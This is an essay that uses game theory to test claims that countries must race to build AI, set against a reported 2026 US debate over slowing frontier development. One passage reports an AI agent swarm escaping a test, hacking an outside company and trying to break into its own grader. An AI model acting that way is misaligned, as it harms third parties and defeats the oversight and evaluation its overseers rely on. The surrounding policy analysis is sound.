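# When claims that a country has no choice but to race hold up

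## What the claim says and where it is made

Governments often justify developing a dangerous technology by arguing that a rival country will build it anyway, so they have no choice but to build it first. President Truman used the phrase "no choice" in 1950 when he approved work on the hydrogen bomb. Today the claim comes up most often about artificial intelligence (AI), with the United States and China as the rivals.

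Anyone who accepts the claim has little reason to keep asking whether the technology is worth its dangers, so it matters when the claim is true. Whether a country does better by racing depends on what it stands to gain or lose in each case and on what its rival is likely to do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives exact conditions on both for racing to be the better choice. Here, to *race* is to develop a technology as fast as possible, with less caution, in order to get it before a rival. *Restraint* is choosing to stop, slow or forgo a technology that one could pursue faster.

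### The claim in strategy documents

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI policy under the heading "Winning the Race". Trump's foreword to The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative because global competitors are racing to exploit the same technologies. The introduction says the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance". Asia Times quoted the plan's reasoning that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits, so the United States and its allies must win this race as America won the space race. This is an argument that winning is very valuable, and it becomes an argument about necessity only if it also explains what happens to the loser.

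The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had gone further in November 2024. MeriTalk reported that the first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the American wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches people at most mental work, though the commission's stricter definition required systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and found a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China and little interest in regulating the industry.

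The US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 instructs the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend). Most statements of the claim leave that comparison out.

China and Britain use milder wording than American officials. China's State Council, in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017, described AI as a new focus of international competition and set out to build a first-mover advantage and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Britain, which has no prospect of outspending the United States or China, adopted an AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 in the hope of becoming an AI "maker" and not merely a "taker". The British worry is dependence on other people's technology, which is a real harm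 but a much smaller one than the defeat American officials describe. A country that fears only dependence has a much weaker case for saying it has no choice but to race.

In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" the United States faced on AI, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). On 8 September he went further, saying that if China came out on top "there is no day after tomorrow", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

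### The dispute of September 2026

Four days later, one of the leading American developers asked the industry to slow down. In June, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development of the most advanced models. Semafor reported that the company said this because Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, was proposing research directions, and seemed to be getting close to designing its own successors. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that in July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if needed.

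On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which asked AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing disasters could keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

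He called the remedy *pacing*, which meant deliberately slowing the most advanced development so that safety work and institutions could keep up. He said this did not mean halting training or technical progress. He had thought little of the calls for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He argued that by 2026 an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without giving up America's lead. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever anyone else did. The remaining steps required cooperation from other companies and eventually from other governments.

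Several competitors agreed. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters, and reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips that most of this work runs on, dismissed the risks as overblown.

Politicians were less receptive. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN the next day that China "will overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI development, according to *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026). Two days later he made nearly the full claim to reporters. He ruled out a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed, "because then we will lose our edge to China", and said this would have consequences for every American family. But in the same remarks,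 reported in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he said that companies should slow down if they wanted to, and he supported independent auditors and transparency from developers.

President Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI, wins". He also denied that there was any reason to slow down. Garekar reports that he called the executives' concerns "a hoax" on a live phone call with Huang, and said robots were not going to take over the world. Trump's former AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, suspected established firms of trying to write rules that would hobble newer ones. He wrote that if the companies were frightened by their unreleased models, they should hold them back and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

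Bessent made a similar point later in the month, this time about liability. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying of the AI companies that "they can slow down any time they want to", and that the government would not relieve them of responsibility for what they built. This is hard to reconcile with his belief that nothing would matter after a Chinese victory, because if the leading American companies did slow down, the country would lose the speed he says it needs.

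Some critics accepted much of the argument but distrusted those making it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could drive a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public, and he did not want the industry to police itself. He wrote that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable.

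*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who held that both American camps wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. There is some support for this view, since Amodei had also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, attributed the call to slow down to nerves about a shrinking lead and predicted that no company would do it: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought Americans expected other countries to act as Americans would in the same position. China's Foreign Ministry spokesman called for joint development and warned against "vicious competition".

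A newspaper article is weak evidence of what China's leaders intend, but it does show that an American proposal of restraint can look from the Chinese side like another move in the competition. The two governments did start talking, and by November they had a dialogue covering model testing and communication about serious incidents. The dialogue included no commitment to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

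Amodei had never rejected the claim altogether. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build it first. He and Johnson therefore use much the same argument against a halt, but they disagree about whether it is also an argument against slowing down.

### Four things "no choice" can mean

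One reason the dispute is hard to follow is that people use the same words for at least four different claims.

Taken literally, "we have no choice" means that no other option exists. Almost nobody in the September dispute can have believed this, since Johnson, Sacks and Bessent all insisted that the companies were free to slow down. The government can also intervene. In June 2026, as Garekar recounts, it used export control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Slowing a whole industry for years would be a far larger undertaking, but being expensive or unpopular would not make it impossible.

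The phrase can also mean that racing is best whatever the rival does. America is better off racing if China races, and does even better by racing if China holds back, because it then takes the prize alone. Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" suggests this reading, because such a prize is worth having whether or not anyone else is competing for it.

A more modest version of the claim is that racing is best given what we believe about the rival. According to Qi, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. Someone who sees that as a dilemma would presumably feel differently if China were certain to slow down. This version is only as reliable as the intelligence about the rival, and it can stop being true when the rival's plans change.

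People who say a country has "no choice" often just mean that some domestic rule should go. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump directed his warnings about China largely at people who want to restrict data centres or slow AI development. Whether such a rule is good depends on how much it delays the technology and what it protects, which will differ from rule to rule. Johnson evidently thought that independent audits were compatible with staying ahead.

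Game theory can test the claim that racing is best whatever the rival does, and the claim that racing is best given what we believe about the rival. It doesn't apply to a country with only one option, because such a country has no decision to make. We also can't use it to work out how many months an audit takes.

### Players, payoffs and best responses

An example with two bakeries on the same street introduces the necessary terms. Each owner must decide whether to open on Sundays, without knowing what the other will decide. The owners are the *players*. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good a result is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. Here it is weekly profit in dollars. If both bakeries stay closed, people buy their bread on Saturday and each owner makes $500. A bakery that opens alone takes some of its neighbour's customers. If both open, they share the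 same customers as before and pay an extra day's wages.

| | Neighbour stays closed | Neighbour opens |
|---|---|---|
| Owner stays closed | Owner 500, neighbour 500 | Owner 350, neighbour 600 |
| Owner opens | Owner 600, neighbour 350 | Owner 400, neighbour 400 |

A *best response* is the action that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. Opening is the owner's best response whether the neighbour stays closed (600 against 500) or opens (400 against 350). An action that is the best response to everything the other player might do is a *dominant strategy*. Opening is dominant for both owners, so both open. The result is an *equilibrium*, a pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing alone. An equilibrium need not be good or fair. Here each owner gets 400, but would get 500 if both stayed closed.

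If Sunday trade is poor, so that a bakery open alone makes only 450, and the other figures stay the same, the best response to a closed neighbour is to stay closed and make 500. The best response to an open neighbour is still to open. Neither strategy is dominant any more, and there are two equilibria, one with both bakeries closed and one with both open. What an owner should do now depends on what she expects her neighbour to do. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the neighbour will open, opening brings her 410 on average (a fifth of 450 plus four fifths of 400) and staying closed brings 380. If she puts the chance at 20%, opening brings 440 and staying closed brings 470. At 50%, both options bring 425.

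In the first situation, an owner can truthfully say that opening is best whatever the neighbour does. In the second, she can say only that it is best given what she believes the neighbour will do, and talking to the neighbour might change her mind. The two situations may look identical from outside, with both bakeries open every Sunday and both owners complaining that they have no choice. Likewise, one cannot tell which situation two racing countries are in without knowing their payoffs.

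### The argument as a list of premises

The claim usually arrives as a single sentence, but it takes several separate statements to support it. Set out in full, they are:

1. Someone can build the technology soon.
2. Coming second is ruinous.
3. The rival will race.
4. Our restraint will not change that.
5. There is no course between racing and stopping.
6. Racing does not itself bring a worse loss than coming second.

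If all six hold, a country should race. People who make the claim tend to assert two or three of them and assume the rest.

Premise 1 is about engineering. If the technology is decades away or impossible, a country gives up little by waiting. For AI, this premise has become hard to dispute in its general form. But swarms of agents next year and machines that outdo people at everything are separate forecasts, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

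Most of the claim's emotional force comes from Premise 2, which Bessent states as "no day after tomorrow." Qi, citing the Stanford AI Index, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, with the lead in various rankings changing hands since early 2025. A small gap may make a race feel more urgent, but the claim depends on how badly the loser fares, which the gap doesn't measure. Racing also doesn't guarantee coming first, so even a ruinous second place justifies racing only to the extent that racing makes second place less likely.

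Premises 3 and 4 are often asserted together, but premise 3 can be true when premise 4 is false. China may be racing, and may be doing so because America is, in which case American restraint would achieve something. This matters even where racing is a dominant strategy. In the first version of the bakery example, opening was dominant only because each owner took the neighbour's decision as fixed. If the neighbour would respond to a closed shop by closing hers too, the owner is choosing between 500 with both closed and 400 with both open, and should stay closed. The claim therefore depends on premise 4 under both of the readings that game theory can test.

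Premise 3, by contrast, matters only if the claim is that racing is best given what we believe about the rival. The claim that racing is best whatever the rival does doesn't depend on the rival's plans, but it does require a reason, missing from the list, to think that racing would still be better if the rival held back. American officials rarely offer one. They talk about what China will do, which suggests that they are making the claim that depends on beliefs about the rival.

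Most of the September dispute was about premise 5. Johnson spoke of a moratorium, but Amodei had proposed a slower pace, which falls between a free-for-all and a halt, as Johnson's own auditors presumably do too. A two-by-two table assumes premise 5 from the start because it gives each player only two actions. That restriction simplifies the table but isn't evidence that the premise is true.

Speakers leave out premise 6 more often than any other. The reasoning from "coming second would be terrible" to "we must race" is sound only if racing is less terrible, and some of the people building AI doubt that it is. Pringle reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade at "low" but as much as 10%. Trump supplies the premise by calling the danger a hoax, and the defence department supplies it by declaring that the risks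 of moving slowly are larger, but neither argues for it. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled away does not support the premise either, since nothing else would matter after an extinction, including whose laboratory had come first. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and refuses to stop, but he says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He makes no exception for the case in which China carries on.

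## Which payoffs would leave a country no choice

When two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, four payoffs determine whether a country has no choice but to race. Game theorists call them T, R, P and S. A country gets T (temptation) if it alone races, R (reward) if both hold back, P (punishment) if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it alone holds back.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
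|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | R | S |
| Country races | T | P |

The rival's payoffs may be different, but the country's best response depends only on its own four, which are shown in the table. The country picks the row and the rival picks the column, so the relevant comparisons are within each column. Racing is better than holding back if T > R when the rival holds back, and if P > S when the rival races. Racing is best whatever the rival does only if both inequalities hold.

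If only one holds, the answer depends on p, the chance that the rival races. Racing then brings (1 − p)T + pP on average and restraint brings (1 − p)R + pS, so racing is better when

(1 − p)(T − R) + p(P − S) > 0.

T − R is what a country gains by racing while its rival pauses, and P − S is the loss it avoids by racing when its rival races too. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), an essay that much of the later literature builds on, the political scientist Robert Jervis called these the offensive and defensive incentives to break off cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its model of a race to superintelligence, which has one threshold for pausing when the rival pauses and another for pausing when the rival races on.

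Public arguments for racing usually cover only P − S. Jervis found an early case in a British army memorandum of 1903. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain alone built, he wrote, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, Britain would be "much worse off". If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. He concluded that Britain should build.

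Jervis pointed out that Nicholson gave T, P and S but left out R, because he never considered neither side building. Nicholson's reasoning shows that Britain should build if Russia does, but it can't show that Britain should build if Russia doesn't. He came close to giving R by accident, because "at present" neither country had a railway there. On his own account, if both countries built, Britain would be where it already was, except that it would have spent the money.

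### When racing is best whatever the rival does

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) begins by setting out the pro-racing view as a matrix. Each cell lists the country's payoff first and the rival's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Country races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The 4 and the 0 reflect a belief that AGI would give whoever controls it a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The authors warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, T > R > P > S. Since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both would get lighter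 sentences if neither talked than if both did.

For a country deciding alone, then, the claim is true in this game. But both countries would get 3 if they held back together and only 2 if they both raced, so each would gain from an enforceable agreement to hold back. Suppose a treaty reliably took 1.5 points from any country that raced, through sanctions or lost trade. Racing against a restrained rival would now bring 2.5 instead of the 3 from joint restraint, so neither side would want to be the first to break the treaty. Racing against a racing rival would still be slightly better than holding back (0.5 against 0). With a penalty above 2 points, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

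W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* makes the same point about citizens, using national defence as its example. Everyone would like to be defended at other people's expense, so nobody contributes voluntarily, and the state solves this by taxing them all. Countries have no government above them to do the same, which makes a prisoner's dilemma between them hard to escape, but that doesn't mean they have no choice. A minister who defends racing by calling it a prisoner's dilemma has conceded that an enforceable deal would be better for the country, and should explain why the country can't get one.

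The best-known examples of the game tend to include a deal among the options. In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, a defence minister deciding what to do about autonomous strike drones can either accelerate or join the rival in signing and enforcing a strict, verifiable limit. Accelerating alone is the minister's best outcome, which makes it tempting. But the other option depends on the limit being verifiable, and if each side could verify and punish a breach, the minister's real choice would be between both accelerating and both stopping.

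No such deal is available if the two middle payoffs change places.

| Deadlock | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Country races | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here T > P > R > S. Racing is still dominant, and both sides now prefer a race to joint restraint. Game theorists call this *deadlock*. For example, if the United States and the Soviet Union had both preferred arms racing to arms control, their diplomats would have had nothing to agree on (Oye 1985, *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*).

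The claim is also true in deadlock, though "no choice" is a strange way to describe a country getting something it wants. It would go on racing even if it could bind its rival by treaty, so the rival is more of an excuse than a cause. One way to tell the two games apart is to ask a government whether it would sign a perfectly enforceable agreement for both sides to hold back. A government whose aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, as in the American action plan, might well say no.

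A model can also have Deadlock payoffs without being meant to make a point about diplomacy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which players choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. The payoffs in a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. This reverses only when the risk that builds up over the whole race is counted, and only once that risk can exceed about 13%.

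### Caring about the lead or about the result

One reason to believe that both inequalities hold is that governments may care more about being ahead than about how well they are doing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) expresses this in a formula, where a country's security equals its own AI capability minus the product of its rival's capability and a positive "rivalry coefficient".

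Suppose a country that races reaches a capability of 2 and one that holds back reaches 1. If the coefficient is 1, only the lead counts. Racing alone gives T = 2 − 1 = 1, and holding back alone gives S = 1 − 2 = −1. R and P are both zero, because neither country leads when both hold back or both race. Racing therefore improves a country's score by one point whatever its rival does, so racing is the dominant choice. No treaty can help, because whatever one side gains the other loses.

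Catalini and his co-authors describe the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side cuts safety to the minimum. Their formula makes racing dominant because it gives capability a positive value and has no term for danger or expense. Rivalry doesn't affect this result, because the rival's capability is the same whichever row the country picks, so its coefficient drops out of the comparison. Even with a coefficient of zero, meaning the country doesn't care about its rival, racing still gains a point in both columns. They do think that misaligned AI is an existential risk, but they leave it out of what each country maximises, arguing that a government will treat it as a distant prospect next to the immediate risk of strategic defeat. That may be a fair description of some governments, but it is an assumption, and it already determines that racing wins.

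The coefficient does affect whether the two countries regret the race. In the example, R exceeds P only if the coefficient is above 1, that is, if each country minds its rival's progress more than it enjoys its own. If the coefficient is below 1, the game is deadlock.

The result changes if racing also brings a loss that a country minds for its own sake, such as money spent or risks run. With the coefficient still at 1 and a loss of half a point for each racer, T = 0.5, R = 0, P = −0.5 and S = −1, which is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If the loss rises to 1.5 points, T falls to −0.5 and P to −1.5. Restraint is then better whatever the other country does, even for a government that cares a great deal about its lead.

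Political scientists debated this question of relative and absolute gains through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Joseph Grieco and other realists held that a state may refuse a beneficial deal if its partner would gain more, because the partner could one day use that advantage against it. Robert Powell answered that the worry should depend on whether using force is a realistic option. Jervis had already set a similar condition. He advised states to make cooperation more rewarding for their rivals, even when the rival got all the extra benefit, because a rival with more to lose is more likely to cooperate. He added in a footnote that this works only if the benefits don't leave the rival better able to threaten the state later.

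I would be too quick to say that this makes relative position a mere matter of pride.

A country that its rival can disarm or coerce is worse off in absolute as well as relative terms. If a lead in AI brings that kind of power, it is prudent to care about the lead. But if AI mostly makes medicines and software cheaper, a country also gains from its rival's progress, and the coefficient might be close to zero or even negative.

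### When it depends on what the rival will do

Now suppose racing alone is worth less than joint restraint, perhaps because the prize is smaller or the haste more harmful than people think.

| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Country races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The *stag hunt*, also called a trust dilemma, is named after a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. In this game, each side does best by doing what the other does (R > T and P > S), and joint restraint is better for both than a joint race.

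As with the bakeries when Sunday trade was poor, the best choice now depends on the rival, and the general condition above gives the exact point at which it changes. With R > T, the condition becomes p(P − S) > (1 − p)(R − T). Collecting the terms in p gives

p > (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

For the numbers in the table, R − T is 1 and P − S is 2, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. At that point both choices bring 2⅔ on average. If the rival is as likely to race as not, racing brings 2.5 and restraint brings 2. Two countries that both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome can therefore still race, because each would need to be more than two thirds sure that the other will show restraint.

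The order of the payoffs was enough to show that racing was dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not settle the choice in a stag hunt. If R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0 stay the same but T rises to 3.9, a 5% chance that the rival races is enough to justify racing. If R = 4, T = 2.1, P = 2 and S = 1.9, the chance has to exceed 95%. The argument "we think they are racing, so we must" therefore depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as on intelligence about the rival.

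Jervis listed the changes that make cooperation more likely, and the formula shows why they work. A larger R or a smaller T raises the threshold by widening the gap between R and T, the top of the fraction. A smaller P or a larger S also raises it, by narrowing the gap between P and S. The effect of S means that a country that can survive being cheated needs less trust in its rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at payoffs on the border of this game. They doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage, so they lower T from 4 to 3, equal to R. With P = 1 and S = 0 in the revised matrix, they conclude that racing is no longer dominant. It is indeed no longer strictly dominant, since a country gains nothing by racing against a restrained rival. But the threshold is now 0/(0 + 1), or zero, so any chance that the rival will race makes racing the better choice. The revised matrix can't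 support the case against racing unless T falls below R. They rely instead on a further argument, that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and they take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race regardless.

If a joint race is the worst outcome of all, more suspicion of the rival points the other way.

| Chicken | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
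| Country holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Country races | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the game of *chicken*, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver does best by driving on while the other swerves, but if the other drives on, swerving is better than crashing. The payoff order is T > R > S > P. Two countries would be in this position if, for example, two hurried projects endangered both countries far more than one did.

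Both R − T and P − S are now negative, so dividing by their sum turns the inequality round. Racing is best when

p < (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)),

which is again one third for these numbers. In the stag hunt, a country should race if it puts the chance that its rival will race above a third. In chicken it should race only if it puts the chance below a third. "They are going to build it anyway" is then an argument for holding back.

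Chicken also gives governments a reason to say they have no choice even when they have one. In Jervis's description, each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, so that the other must back down to avoid disaster. A driver who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel has a great advantage, and so does a government that has persuaded its rival it can't stop. Jervis gives the example of de Gaulle, who got his way by threatening to break up the Common Market, which his partners valued too much to lose. Outsiders should therefore be wary of treating a government's claim that it has no choice as evidence about the payoffs.

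### When the claim is false

In the remaining game, the country does better by holding back in both columns.

| Harmony | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Country races | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is *harmony*, where R > T and S > P. The country may still dislike what its rival does, since it gets 2 instead of 4 when the rival races, but racing in response would only bring it down to 1. The claim that it has no choice but to race is therefore false whatever it believes about the rival. Oye gives the example of convinced free traders, who think open markets are best for a country even if every other country imposes tariffs. He notes that such people are more common in economics faculties than in trade ministries. Harmony gets little attention because countries in it have no quarrel to study. When no country races to build a technology, the reason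 may be that none of them thinks it worth racing for.

### Which game is an arms race?

Writers on arms races have disagreed about this for decades. Jervis used both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In his stag hunt, a state's first choice is for everyone to disarm, and its second is to be armed while others are not. It may still arm because the other side might misunderstand the situation, lose control of its impulses or doubt someone else's reliability. Voicing any of these suspicions makes the others more suspicious too. The prisoner's dilemma adds a motive other than fear, which is the gain from exploiting a rival that has disarmed. Jervis thought that if war became damaging enough, either game could turn into chicken.

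In a 1971 article, Glenn Snyder compared the prisoner's dilemma, which he associated with the security problem that drives states to arm, and chicken, which he associated with crises in which each side tries to make the other give way. He later combined the two in a note to *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984), which treats the basic contest for security as a prisoner's dilemma that the states have already settled by arming against each other. Within that rivalry they play a series of smaller games. If the opponent is content with things as they are, the smaller game is a stag hunt. If the opponent wants to expand but would rather not fight, it is a kind of chicken. A state presumably knows its own preferences but not its opponent's, so it doesn't know which game it is in, and firmness that would be wise in one could be a blunder in the other.

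Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, thought the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt were usually poor models of international conflict. Oye passes on his advice that when two states are in conflict, an analyst should first ask whether they have any common interest, and only then why they failed to act on it. The advice assumes that a lack of common interest is the more likely explanation.

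This is a useful corrective for AI, where people often pick a game by analogy. *GT-HarmBench* classes capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, treat the whole contest between America and China as a stag hunt. They argue that one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it (people in other countries can download the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models, for example), and that both countries gain from trade and from avoiding dangerous mistakes. These are good reasons to think that R is greater than P, but they don't show that R is greater than T, which is what separates a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries can share software and still each want a decisive military advantage over the other.

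Watching the race won't settle the matter either, because once both countries are racing, the only payoff anyone can observe is P.

The two countries may face different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues find a region of their model, which they call Subversion, where the leading country does best to pause and the one behind does best to race. The leader has a good chance of staying ahead even with careful development, and it fears a catastrophe more than it wants a faster win. The laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The claim that a country does better by racing is then true for the laggard but false for the leader.

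## How a danger shared by both sides changes the payoffs

A country that races for a dangerous technology may cause a *shared catastrophe*, a disaster that kills its own people along with its rival's, whoever wins the race. The usual example is losing control of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Several researchers have added this danger to the payoffs. Whether it gives a country reason to hold back depends heavily on whether its rival is holding back too.

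A danger that falls only on the racer is easier to analyse. It lowers T and P, the two payoffs from racing, and leaves R and S unchanged. If it is large enough, racing is a mistake whatever the rival does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses a risk like this, which builds up over the race and falls only on the player who develops unsafely. A shared catastrophe also lowers S, because a country that held back still suffers from its rival's disaster. The shared danger therefore makes it less attractive to be the only one racing, without making it any safer to hold back against a rival who races.

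### The first model of an AI race

Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

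A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). A team that takes fewer precautions is more likely to finish first, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. In equilibrium, these two effects balance.

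When two teams are at full enmity, have capabilities between 0 and 1, and know neither their own capability nor their rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take full precautions and the danger disappears. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%. If two hostile teams know both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because a leader that knows its rival is close reduces its precautions to stay ahead.

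Armstrong and his co-authors explained why competitors skimp on safety. Every team in their model is already racing, so they did not address whether a country should race at all. In their model, a disaster also can't be worse than the worst defeat. In later models, countries can hold back, and losing control can be far worse than losing the race.

### A threshold for the chance of doom

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher's blog post, models the shared danger with two values and a probability. W is the value of winning the race with the AI under control, and losing to a rival whose AI is under control is worth −W. D, a negative number, is the value of doom, and q is the chance that the winner loses control. If neither country builds superintelligence, the payoff is 0 for both. If both race, each is equally likely to come first.

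| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −(1 − q)W + qD |
| Country races | (1 − q)W + qD | qD |

Racing against a restrained rival pays only if (1 − q)W is larger than q|D|, where |D| is the size of the harm. Rearranged, the condition is

q < W / (W + |D|).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk of doom is below a certain threshold and a stag hunt if it is above. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

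In the right-hand column, qD appears in both cells and cancels. If the rival races, racing is better by (1 − q)W. This advantage is positive unless doom is certain, and it doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe would be.

The post answers two writers who think an agreement is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the temptation to break out of any arms control deal would be too great. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good, which is implausible if doom means human extinction. But Ash was worried about a rival that builds superintelligence in secret and switches it on, and the post's payoffs support his view in that case, since a country facing such a rival does better by racing.

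Above the threshold, whether a country should race depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race. With W = 1, D = −9 and q = 20%, T is −1, R is 0, P is −1.8 and S is −2.6. By the stag hunt formula, a country should then race only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above 56%. The post's author correctly points out that how bad it is to lose to a rival doesn't affect the level of danger at which the prisoner's dilemma ends, but it does affect how much trust a country needs. If the payoff from losing were −5 instead of −1, a 30% chance that the rival will race would be enough to justify racing.

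### Two speeds instead of a halt

The assumption that nothing happens unless somebody races doesn't fit a technology that both countries are developing anyway. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, assumes that exactly one of two countries will build AGI whatever they choose. Each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects precautions. Restraint therefore means keeping to the baseline pace, which is much closer to Amodei's pacing than to a moratorium.

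The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below 50%. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the harm from loss of control, misuse or a war between great powers.

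A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The improvement is 0.5 − x, and it is worth the difference between first and second place, A − B. Racing is therefore dominant only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

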